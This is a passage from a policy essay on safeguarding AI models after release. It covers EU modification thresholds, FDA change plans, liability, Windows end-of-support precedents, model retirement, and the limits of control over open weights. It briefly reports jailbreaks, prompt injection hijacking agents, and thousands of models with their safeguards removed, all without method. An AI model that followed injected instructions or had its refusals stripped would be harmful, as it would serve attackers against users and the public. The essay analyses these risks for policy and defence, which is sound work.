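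A different test applies when another company modifies the model. The European Commission asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative rule, it assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A company that makes such a change becomes a provider, but the Commission's *General FAQ* limits its documentation duties to the changes it made and the new training data it used.

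For a language model, a common estimate of the computing needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations (basic sums), *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 3 × 10^25 operations. The line for another company is a third of that, or 10^25. This happens to equal the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but the two thresholds are separate.

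Suppose the other company fine-tunes the model to refuse dangerous requests, using 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. By the same formula, this takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/33,000 of the threshold. Some training methods also make the model write and score many practice answers. If that increased the computing a thousandfold, the total would still be only 3% of the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning would need about 3.3 billion examples of that length to reach it.

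If a company can't determine or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a substitute threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. In the example, the substitute would be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, still some 11,000 times more than the fine-tuning needs. No realistic safety fine-tune would reach either threshold. Retraining from scratch on filtered data would, but the result would be a new model anyway.

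### What the compute test misses

The Commission uses training compute partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but admits that it is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It is an even poorer measure of how much an update changes a model's risk. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests could take the same amount of compute as teaching it to answer them. Connecting a model to new tools can also make it more dangerous without any training. And a company could exceed the compute threshold by training a model on a huge collection of harmless legal documents.

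*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission will assess significant changes case by case but expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. In principle, the Commission could decide that removing a model's refusals significantly changed its systemic risk, even if doing so took little compute. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, so a company that used less would have good reason to think it didn't count as a provider.

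The high threshold lets companies add safeguards to someone else's model without becoming its provider, but it also lets them remove safeguards on the same terms. The Commission could keep the compute test and add a second test for whether the modification removes protection that the original provider relied on in its risk assessment.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed process for planned changes to AI medical devices. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Congress wrote this approach into law in December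 2022.

One early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software gives medical staff instructions for moving the probe when they take ultrasound images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future modifications.

The AI Act's exception for planned changes works on the same principle, but the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas under the Act the providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own. The American approach takes more work at the start, but the manufacturer then knows that the regulator has accepted the plan, and patients have an independent check on it.

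Neither system deals easily with a safeguard that nobody has invented yet. But a provider's plan could specify the results a new safeguard must achieve rather than the technology it must use. The hiring company might state that it will replace its filter with any new one that catches at least as many hidden instructions and doesn't wrongly reject more applicants from any group it tests. It would need to add new tricks to the test as applicants invented them. The FDA might find this plan too general because it expects plans to describe specific changes, but the AI Office could say in its guidelines what evidence would make such a plan acceptable.

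### Liability after a substantial update

The EU's Product Liability Directive, which can make companies pay for harm from missing updates, uses product safety law's threshold for substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A safeguard that only reduces risk doesn't meet this test.

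If a manufacturer substantially modifies a product through an update, the law treats the product as newly supplied on the date of the update. The ten-year limit on liability restarts, and the manufacturer can't escape liability for a defect in the update by showing that the original product was safe. A substantial update might also bring a model released in 2025 under the Directive, which otherwise wouldn't cover it.

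A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can defend itself by showing that the defect was in a part its modification didn't affect.

For high-risk systems, the meaning of "affects" in the AI Act matters even more because the Directive relies on product safety law. If a risk-reducing filter counted as a substantial modification under the Act, it would probably count as one for liability too, which would be another reason to leave an old system unchanged.

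### Four updates compared

The table shows how these rules apply to four updates that the original developer might make. The answers for high-risk systems assume that the provider didn't plan the change in its first assessment.

| Update | New assessment of a high-risk system? | New general-purpose model? | Could an advance plan cover it? | Substantial for liability where no safety-law threshold exists? |
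|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filter | Probably not, unless it creates a new risk | No | Yes | Not if it only reduces risk |
| Refusal fine-tune | Possibly, if other behaviour changes | No | Yes, with tests of other behaviour | Only if it adds or changes a hazard |
| Unlearning pass | Possibly, especially if it damages useful knowledge | No | Perhaps, for a narrow subject | Only if it adds or changes a hazard |
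| Replacement base model under the same name | Probably | Yes | Only with a very detailed plan | Probably, if it brings new hazards |

A filter is the easiest of the four to add without legal consequences, because the provider can measure exactly what it blocks. Fine-tuning needs broader tests because it can also change behavior the provider didn't mean to change. For example, training a hiring model to refuse requests for personal information might also make it ignore relevant details in a CV.

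Unlearning carries a greater risk of this kind. A hospital's AI system that had unlearned how to make poisons might also give worse advice about drug overdoses. That would be a new danger, so the provider should expect to do a new assessment.

Replacing the base model changes far more than the other three updates, even if customers see the same name. The new model had its own pre-training run, so under the Commission's guidelines it begins a new lifecycle, and the old model's 2027 deadline doesn't apply to it. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model should therefore use a fixed version where it can. Otherwise the supplier could suddenly replace the base model and leave the company with a system it has never assessed.

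## Ending support and patching after support has ended

End of support is the date after which a supplier no longer promises to fix faults in a product. Software companies set such dates because maintaining every old version indefinitely would be expensive. But many customers keep using the old product, and attackers keep looking for flaws in it. Microsoft has faced this problem repeatedly with Windows, and its decisions are a useful precedent for what a developer might owe people who still use an old AI model.

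### Windows XP and WannaCry

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and ended ordinary support for it in April 2014. Organisations could still pay for "custom support", which included new security patches. Three years later, XP ran on roughly 5 to 7% of desktop computers, according to estimates based on web traffic.

In March 2017, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in how Windows shares files. Krebs on Security (2017) explains that organisations running Windows XP couldn't apply the update because Microsoft no longer supplied patches for XP. On 12 May, malicious software called WannaCry began spreading through the flaw, encrypting people's files and demanding money to unlock them. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks* (2017) reports that the victims included England's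 National Health Service.

Microsoft responded within about a day by releasing a free patch for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003. In *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017), the company called this step "highly unusual" and justified it by the potential impact on customers and their businesses. It said it was making an update for systems "in custom support only" broadly available, which suggests that it had already written the patch for paying customers.

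If so, giving the patch to everyone would have cost Microsoft little in March, when the flaw was just as dangerous. By analogy with ALARP, the company should probably have done so then. Microsoft could reply that free patches reward people who don't upgrade and are unfair to those who paid for support. That argument is reasonable for ordinary flaws but much weaker for a flaw that lets one infected computer attack others, because the owner who didn't upgrade isn't the only person at risk.

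However, the security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers it detected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Their owners could have installed the fix two months earlier, so the lack of a free XP patch doesn't explain most of the damage.

### BlueKeep

Microsoft acted sooner in May 2019, when it learned of a flaw, known as BlueKeep, in Remote Desktop Services, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. Attackers could exploit it without a password or any action by the user, so malicious software could spread from one vulnerable computer to the next. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) reports that the company had seen no attacks but thought it "highly likely" that someone would write one. Microsoft therefore released patches for XP and Windows Server 2003, five years after support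 for XP had ended.

This is a better precedent than WannaCry because Microsoft acted before people were hurt. The likely harm was severe and could spread to third parties, and Microsoft was already fixing the same flaw in Windows 7.

Owners of the unsupported systems had to find and install the patch themselves. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for CVE-2019-0708* directed them to the Microsoft Update Catalog, whereas supported computers with automatic updates turned on received the fix automatically. Two weeks after the patch's release, the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found about 950,000 computers still vulnerable. His count included supported versions of Windows and missed computers he couldn't reach from the public internet. Attackers later used BlueKeep to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but no worm on the scale of WannaCry followed.

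A setting called Network Level Authentication partly protected some computers by making people log in before they could reach the flaw. This stopped a worm but not an attacker with a stolen password, and Microsoft still advised the owners to install the patch. Windows 8 and Windows 10 didn't have the flaw. Microsoft attributed this to its investment in security, which often involves architectural changes that it can't add to older versions. So even in ordinary software, some safeguards are available only in a new product.

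### Windows 10

Support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025, ten years after its release. Sims reports in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027* that about a billion PCs were still running Windows 10 at the end of 2025, and that hundreds of millions of them didn't meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11. He took the figure of a billion from an earnings call by Dell, which profits when people replace old PCs.

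Under Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, individual users can still get critical and important security updates, but not technical support or new features. They can pay $30 once, redeem 1,000 points from Microsoft's loyalty scheme, or enrol free if they sync their settings to a Microsoft account. Help Net Security's *European Windows 10 users get an additional year of free security updates* reports that Microsoft dropped the syncing requirement in the European Economic Area after the consumer group Euroconsumers argued that paid or conditional access would break the EU's Digital Markets Act.

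The consumer programme was due to end in October 2026. In June, Microsoft extended it to 12 October 2027 without a formal announcement, saying customers needed more time to move to a new PC (Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year of free security* (2026)).

Businesses pay much more: $61 per device for the first year, with the price doubling each year for up to three years (Microsoft, *Cost and coverage*). A company with 1,000 PCs would pay $61,000, then $122,000, then $244,000, for a total of $427,000. The rising price encourages companies to leave Windows 10, and Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, considers it the main reason they are leaving now.

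Because Microsoft has to produce patches for these businesses until October 2028, giving the same patches to individuals adds fairly little engineering work. The company loses some fees and perhaps some sales of Windows 11. But the free programme protects people who can't afford a new computer and reduces the number of machines that criminals can use to attack others.

Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many computers have gone without the updates. CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm StatCounter showing that Windows 10's share fell from 43.78% in September 2025 to 27.77% a year later. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) cautions that StatCounter estimates these shares from website visits. Hale's *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (2026) gives a lower share of 16.9% for July 2026 and reports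 that the average Windows 10 computer had about three times as many active vulnerabilities as one with Windows 11. None of these shares separates computers that receive extended updates from those that don't.

If Windows 10's share, as measured by StatCounter, fell by the same proportion over the next year, about 18% of PCs would still run it when the consumer updates end, and Microsoft would face the same decision again.

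### The support period under the Cyber Resilience Act

Microsoft chose to release these patches. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will make security support a legal duty for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must set a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Lawmakers gave operating systems as an example of products that need longer support.

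During the support period, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities effectively and provide free security updates. It must also tell buyers the month and year support will end. National authorities will publish average support periods for different kinds of product, and the European Commission can set a minimum for a category if manufacturers choose periods that are too short.

The Act doesn't require patches after the support period ends, even for a flaw as serious as BlueKeep. Lawmakers only suggested that manufacturers then consider releasing the source code, either to the public or to a company that promises to keep patching it. A manufacturer that underestimates how long people will use its product can therefore set the end date too early and stop patching while many of them still depend on it.

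Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more information within 72. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

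Under Article 69 of *The Cyber Resilience Act* (full text on cyberresilienceact.eu), products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet the security requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duties cover these older products too, so a manufacturer may have to report an attack on a product that the Act doesn't require it to patch. Patching it wouldn't normally count as a substantial modification.

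### Open-source software and its stewards

Free and open-source software comes under the Act only if someone supplies it commercially. They can do that by charging for the software or by using it to sell other services. A volunteer who publishes code without making money from it isn't a manufacturer, and a website doesn't become a supplier just by hosting the code.

Lawmakers set lighter rules for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as software foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. Under Article 24, a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities and incidents. It doesn't have to guarantee a five-year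 support period, and authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules.

The lighter regime makes sense because a foundation often has little money and can't order volunteers to write a patch. It would be much harder to justify for a large AI company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services.

### When the Act covers an AI model

Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies depends partly on how people reach the model. The Commission's guidance of July 2026, summarised in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, distinguishes software that runs on the user's side from software that the user only accesses remotely. The Act generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a web browser, but it does cover an app that they install on a phone.

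A hosted model can still come under the Act through such an app, because the Act also covers remote data processing that the app needs for one of its functions, if the app's manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed. A chatbot company's own app usually can't answer questions without the company's model, so the model probably counts. The same model might therefore be covered when people use it through the app but not through the website. If the app relied on another company's model, the Act probably wouldn't treat that model as part of the product.

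It is less clear whether the Act covers downloaded weights, because it defines software as computer code and a file of weights consists of numbers. A company could argue that the file alone isn't software, though the argument would be weaker if the download included the code needed to run the model. If the download does count as software, the developer's duties depend on whether it supplies the model commercially. As under the Product Liability Directive, many open-weight models may not count as open source.

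Even when the Act covers a model, it provides only limited protection, because it deals with cybersecurity. If a prompt injection can make an AI agent send private files to an attacker, the agent has an ordinary security vulnerability. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon doesn't give anyone access to another person's computer, so it probably falls outside the duty to patch. The AI Act and product liability law are more relevant to that danger.

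### How AI companies retire their models

AI companies withdraw models much sooner than Microsoft stops supporting Windows, and they usually give less warning.

| Product | Time from release to end of support or access | Notice of the final date |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | About 12½ years | Several years |
| Windows 10 | About 10 years | Several years |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months (planned) | About 2 months |
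| Final versions of Gemini 1.5 | 12 months | About a year |
| GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's API | Under 5 months | 3 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Google has often listed a retirement date from the start, as it did for the final versions of Gemini 1.5. OpenAI's notice has varied more. It gave API customers a year's notice before shutting down a long-context version of GPT-4, but gave ChatGPT users only 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o, which added to the protests over that model's retirement.

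Retiring a hosted model at short notice is mainly a problem for customers' businesses, because nobody can keep using an unprotected copy once the company switches it off. People could do this with Windows XP after Microsoft ended support. The safety problem comes earlier, while the company is still selling the model but has moved its engineers to a newer one. Anthropic's retirement policy has included a "legacy" stage, in which a model remains available but no longer receives updates. A company can still update the filters around such a model, and it should do so for as long as customers are using it.

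In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value some users place on particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have interests. This isn't a promise of support, because a model that is stored but not in use needs no patches.

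Preserving old models' weights helps with retrofitting. If someone discovers a new kind of attack, Anthropic can test whether its old models were vulnerable and look for signs of the attack in any records it still has. It can also bring an old model back, though it should add current safeguards first. However, the company has to protect the stored weights from theft indefinitely, because a thief could run an old model without any of the filters Anthropic had placed around it.

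None of the leading open-weight developers appears to promise a support period for downloaded weights. Some, such as Mistral, publish retirement dates for models on their own servers, but those dates don't apply to downloaded copies. A business that builds a product on open weights may therefore not know whether the developer will investigate a weakness discovered next year. Releasing a newer version doesn't commit a developer to fixing the old one.

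### Where the comparison with patching fails

A software patch usually corrects an identified fault. The patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited changed how Windows handled certain file-sharing messages without disabling file sharing. Owners could also check whether their computers had the patch.

A model's dangerous ability may not come from a separate fault that a developer can correct. The knowledge that would help someone make a nerve agent overlaps with what a chemistry teacher or a doctor treating poisoning needs to know, and it is spread across many weights. Unlearning often hides this knowledge without removing it. A developer can measure how often attacks succeed before and after a change, but can't confirm that the ability is gone, whereas a technician can confirm that a computer has a patch.

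Some faults in AI systems are much more like software bugs. If a company forgets to connect a filter to one of its apps, an engineer can find the mistake and correct it. When the fault is in a hosted service, the developer is in a better position than Microsoft was, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to install the fix.

Downloaded weights have no equivalent of Windows Update, so the benefit of a published fix depends on who installs it. Let *B* be the value of the harm the fix would prevent if everyone installed it, and *q* the share of that harm it prevents in practice. By analogy with ALARP, the developer should publish the fix unless

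*C* > *D* × *q* × *B*,

where *C* is the cost and *D* the disproportion factor. Suppose a fix costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of harm if everyone used it. With a factor of 2, the developer should publish it if it would prevent at least 2.5% of that harm.

If a fix protects the person who installs it, *q* could easily exceed 2.5%. Most owners of Windows computers don't want criminals to encrypt their files, and most businesses running an AI agent don't want hidden instructions to take control of it. Many will still be slow to update, as many Windows owners were with BlueKeep.

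A safeguard against deliberate misuse is different because it restricts the person who has to install it. Someone who downloaded a model to make illegal images or plan an attack will keep the old copy. Even if 95% of owners installed the fix, *q* could be close to zero, because the other 5% could include nearly everyone who meant to cause harm.

An open-weight developer could still offer a useful support period to owners who want its help. It could promise to investigate reported weaknesses, warn users about serious ones and keep publishing compatible filters until a stated date. Companies that run the model for their own customers would benefit most, since they have a reason to install the filters and can apply them to everyone who uses their service.

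## What control remains after weights are released

A developer that has published a model's weights still has some influence over how people use them. It can enforce its licence, close or restrict its download page, release a safer version, warn the users it knows about and trace modified copies. Hosting platforms can delete copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. These measures work mainly on people who want to follow the rules or won't go to much trouble to break them. None of them can stop someone who already has a copy from running it privately.

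### How many copies there are

Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The number of users is smaller, because one company's servers may download the same files repeatedly. Even if only 1% of the downloads went to new users, about 30,000 people or businesses a month would get a copy that OpenAI can't take back.

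Uploaders openly advertise thousands of other models on Hugging Face as having had their safeguards removed. The platform hosted more than 6,500 of them in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 11 November 2026), an article on the AI news site Transformer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 under just one of the labels that uploaders use.

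Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched more systematically and found 12,360 repositories (pages of files) linked to the removal of safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 held original modified models, while 8,164 held compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. These totals are approximate because the researchers sorted the results with a language model and didn't check its accuracy against human judgement. The number of new original modified models rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, when a new tool made removing safeguards easier.

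These counts are a poor guide to danger. About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are small enough to run on a laptop and usually much less capable than the leading open models.

### Licence terms

A licence mainly influences businesses that have a reputation and assets to lose. Meta's licence prohibits military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. To enforce a licence, a developer has to find out who broke it and sue them in a court with power over them. It is unlikely to be able to do either when the user is anonymous or a foreign army.

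Many developers use standard software licences, such as MIT or Apache, which mainly cover copying and don't restrict particular uses. The Apache licence is irrevocable, so a developer can't later require existing users to install a new safeguard, but it could include that requirement in the licence for its next model. A company that runs that model for its own customers would probably comply, because it could otherwise lose the right to use it.

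### The developer's own page

Taking down a model's official download page affects people who don't yet have the model and would look for it there. Casper and colleagues accept that this can make a model much less accessible. The most complete example is the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator.

The effect of a takedown depends on who else has copied the files. Garcia and colleagues found that other people had repackaged one producer's 192 modified models about 1,800 times. If that producer deleted its page, most users could get a copy from someone else, often in a more convenient format.

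A developer can also keep the page but gate it, so that people have to log in, identify themselves, accept the terms and sometimes wait for approval. A gate deters casual misusers and gives the developer a list of people to contact if it discovers a fault. It fails if one approved person shares the files. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. A gate added months after an open release is weaker, because ungated copies already exist.

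### Removal by a hosting platform

A platform can delete model copies that the developer cannot. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove such material and suspend the accounts of people who post it.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reports that many similar models remained. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of his article, adds that the same uploader still offered other models without safeguards, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader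 claimed to have successfully tested a version's ability to write ransomware.

Uploaders have an interest in exaggerating what their models will do, but Anthropic's tests give independent reason for concern about this one. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a test once someone had removed its safeguards.

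何's summary includes no response from Hugging Face to these findings. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf has defended open models more generally. ETN's Finnish article *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports a talk he gave in Helsinki. He explains that safety restrictions on closed models stopped the company from using them to analyse July's attack on its servers, so it used an open one. He accepts that the features that help defenders can also help attackers. The company's experience is a good reason to host adaptable models, but it doesn't explain why Hugging Face would remove one model and leave a similar one from the same uploader.

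This may be because the policy is easier to apply to a model's advertising than to its abilities. A model that its uploader describes as a hacking tool clearly breaks the rules, while one that refuses nothing may not, even if it writes the same code. But uploaders can easily evade a rule that depends on advertising by changing the description and uploading the same weights again.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of them and put them on Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which judges that the copies broke Hugging Face's rules on sexual content. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out that the policy didn't explicitly forbid models of real people, and that such models can also produce innocent pictures. Hugging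 Face later removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes after journalists reported them. But in June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that many others were still available and that most of the users from its earlier investigation still had accounts.

Hugging Face sometimes labels a model instead of removing it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 language models without safeguards on the platform and found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of them as unsuitable for some audiences. Anyone can report a repository, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, doing so opens a public discussion. This lets other users add evidence, but it may also alert the uploader and draw attention to the model before anyone removes it. A private reporting route would be better for dangerous models.

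### Cloud and inference companies

Inference companies run models on their own servers and charge customers for access. They and the large cloud companies can do more to prevent misuse of big models than of small ones. At one byte per weight, a model with 500 billion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than most people's computers have. Someone who wants to misuse such a model usually has to rent equipment, and the company renting it out can refuse to serve them. The company can't stop someone from misusing a small model on their own laptop.

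A company that hosts a model can also add external safeguards to it, just as the original developer could with a hosted model. Hugging Face's Spaces service, for example, lets users run AI apps in its cloud. In June 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing apps there, and seven undressed a woman in an AI-generated photograph on request. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that only 3% of the Spaces the group audited moderated their output at all. Hugging Face didn't make most of the models these apps use, but it could require a filter on apps that run in its own cloud.

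Some companies want to serve customers that others turn away. Garcia and colleagues report that Venice.ai commissioned a model without the usual safeguards and sells access to several others. If one host refuses a model, people who want to misuse it can therefore switch to another host, though they may have to pay more or accept a weaker model.

Infrastructure companies still have considerable control over services that depend on them. MrDeepfakes, a large website for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a provider it relied on withdrew service.

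### Safer successors, warnings and tracing

Publishing a safer successor works best when people want the new model for other reasons. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so many users switch quickly. But some won't switch if the safeguard removes something they valued. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 on images filtered for explicit material, and many people stayed with version 1.5. A more capable successor can also become more dangerous than the old model once someone removes its safeguards.

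Warnings reach businesses and researchers whose contact details the developer has, and anyone who still checks the model's page. A model card can include a warning from the start, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, but it is harder to warn people about a weakness discovered later. The security company Mindgard found a way to make Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 give instructions for making chemical weapons, and told Moonshot. CBS News reported that Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard or to the network's request for comment. A warning could have prompted companies running Kimi for customers to add a filter. It wouldn't have restrained anyone who wanted the instructions, so the developer should leave details that would help them out of the warning.

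Tracing can help a developer find models modified from its own. On Hugging Face, a tag can record a model's parent, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses these tags to count how many new models people build from each original. Garcia and colleagues could identify the origin of about 94% of the repositories they found. Most of the others were copies with custom names and no record of a parent. Someone might also use this method to hide a model's origin deliberately.

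Researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent, the model it was derived from, using the weights alone. Casper and colleagues explain that comparing two models takes little computation, but tracing the parents of every model on Hugging Face this way would require millions of comparisons. The methods also struggle with models that combine several parents. A developer could reasonably use these methods to check a suspicious upload before asking a platform to remove it. Tracing a model's parent doesn't stop anyone from using the model, and it can't find copies that people never put online.

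### What a patch is worth after release

To estimate what a patch for open weights would achieve, the developer has to consider ordinary users and deliberate misusers separately. If a patch removes a share *r* of the harm caused by those who install it, its monthly benefit is

*B* = *r* × (*a* × *H*₁ + *m* × *H*₂),

where *H*₁ is the accidental harm caused by ordinary users and *H*₂ the harm from deliberate misuse. The shares of each group that install the patch are *a* and *m*.

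Suppose a model causes £400,000 of harm a month, £300,000 of it through deliberate misuse. A patch removes 75% of the harm caused by people who install it, and 60% of ordinary users and 2% of misusers install it. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that people who install the patch would otherwise have caused as much harm as those who don't.

| | Monthly harm | Share who install the patch | Harm prevented with open weights | Harm prevented if hosted |
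|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | £100,000 | 60% | £45,000 | £75,000 |
| Deliberate misusers | £300,000 | 2% | £4,500 | £225,000 |
| Total | £400,000 | | £49,500 | £300,000 |

The same safeguard is worth about six times as much on a hosted model as on an open-weight one. With open weights, ordinary users account for 91% of the benefit, although they cause only a quarter of the harm. Even if all of them installed the patch, the benefit would rise only to £79,500.

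Such a patch can still be worth publishing. At a disproportion factor of 2, a patch that cost £2 million to develop and nothing to maintain would be due if people kept using the model for about 20 months. The developer can easily increase adoption by replacing the old file on its page, so that new users get the patched version unless they look for the old one.

A patch aimed only at deliberate misuse is much harder to justify. Over two years it would prevent £108,000 of harm, so even at a factor of 10 the developer could refuse to spend more than £1.08 million on it. Deliberate misuse would cause £7.2 million of harm over the same period. After release, a developer should therefore focus its patches on accidents and on attacks that users want to stop, such as prompt injection.

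Working with the companies that run the model for others would be a better way to reduce deliberate misuse. If a fifth of the misuse passed through those companies, they all installed the patch, and the misusers didn't go elsewhere, this would prevent another £45,000 of harm a month, as much as all the ordinary users prevent in the example.

### Whether removal adds useful friction

People disagree about whether platforms should remove dangerous models when determined misusers can find other copies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that they should. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, and US law can reach both. A ban would push dangerous models underground, making them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. MacCarthy compares such a ban to those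 on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

MacCarthy quotes the opposing view of the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes. On this view, a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would still download the model. Security teams also have lawful uses for models that don't refuse requests. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that these teams need models as capable as those attackers use. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, has a commercial interest in open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, but his company has a commercial interest too, because it sells closed models.

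Research on removals partly supports Peng. *Monet* (2026) found that after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, many image models built for harmful services quickly appeared on a less moderated archive. Uploaders also added 451 new models of this kind to Civitai itself in April and 446 in May, so the new rules barely slowed uploads at first.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other websites for 48 weeks to study the effects of MrDeepfakes closing, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a law against such images. They estimated how much deepfake activity to expect on each site from its other kinds of pornography, and activity rose above that level on all three. This is good evidence that some users moved, but it doesn't show that total activity stayed the same, because the researchers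 didn't subtract the activity that ended on MrDeepfakes. On one site, the increase began before the closure. Earlier research on banning online communities is mixed, and the finding may not apply to large models, because running one is harder than sharing a ready-made image.

The best evidence that friction reduces use comes from how people choose models. Garcia and colleagues found that the number of new apps built on models without safeguards rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began when Ollama, a tool for running models locally, made installation easier, several months before the supply of modified models surged. If convenience increases use that much, making models less convenient should reduce it. The timing is only suggestive, though, because interest in AI apps of every kind was growing.

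Even a small benefit can compare well with a patch's. In the invented example, a removal that made one misuser in ten give up would prevent £30,000 of harm a month, more than six times what the patch achieves against misuse. But if 60,000 lawful users each lost more than 50p a month in time and trouble, their losses would outweigh that benefit.

How much a removal burdens lawful users depends on what the platform removes. Garcia and colleagues classed 25% of the apps they found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. They also found that three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies, so a platform could reduce supply faster by acting against a few accounts than by pursuing more than a thousand producers. However, one of those accounts has more than 26,000 models, and only a small share of them lack safeguards, so closing it would mostly hurt people who had done nothing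 wrong.

The code-sharing site GitHub allows dual-use security research but prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks. A model platform could follow the same principle by deleting models advertised for attacks, along with their compressed copies, and restricting other high-risk models to verified researchers. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher whom 何 quotes, wants a similar middle ground between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits. These restrictions would inconvenience some legitimate users, but much less than a ban, and would deter casual misusers who are unwilling to spend a few hours searching.

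### Whether the duty ends at release

ALARP covers only risks that a duty-holder can control or mitigate. By analogy, a developer might argue that its duty ends once it has published a model's weights, because other people decide what to do with the copies and requiring the developer to retrofit copies it can't reach would be pointless.

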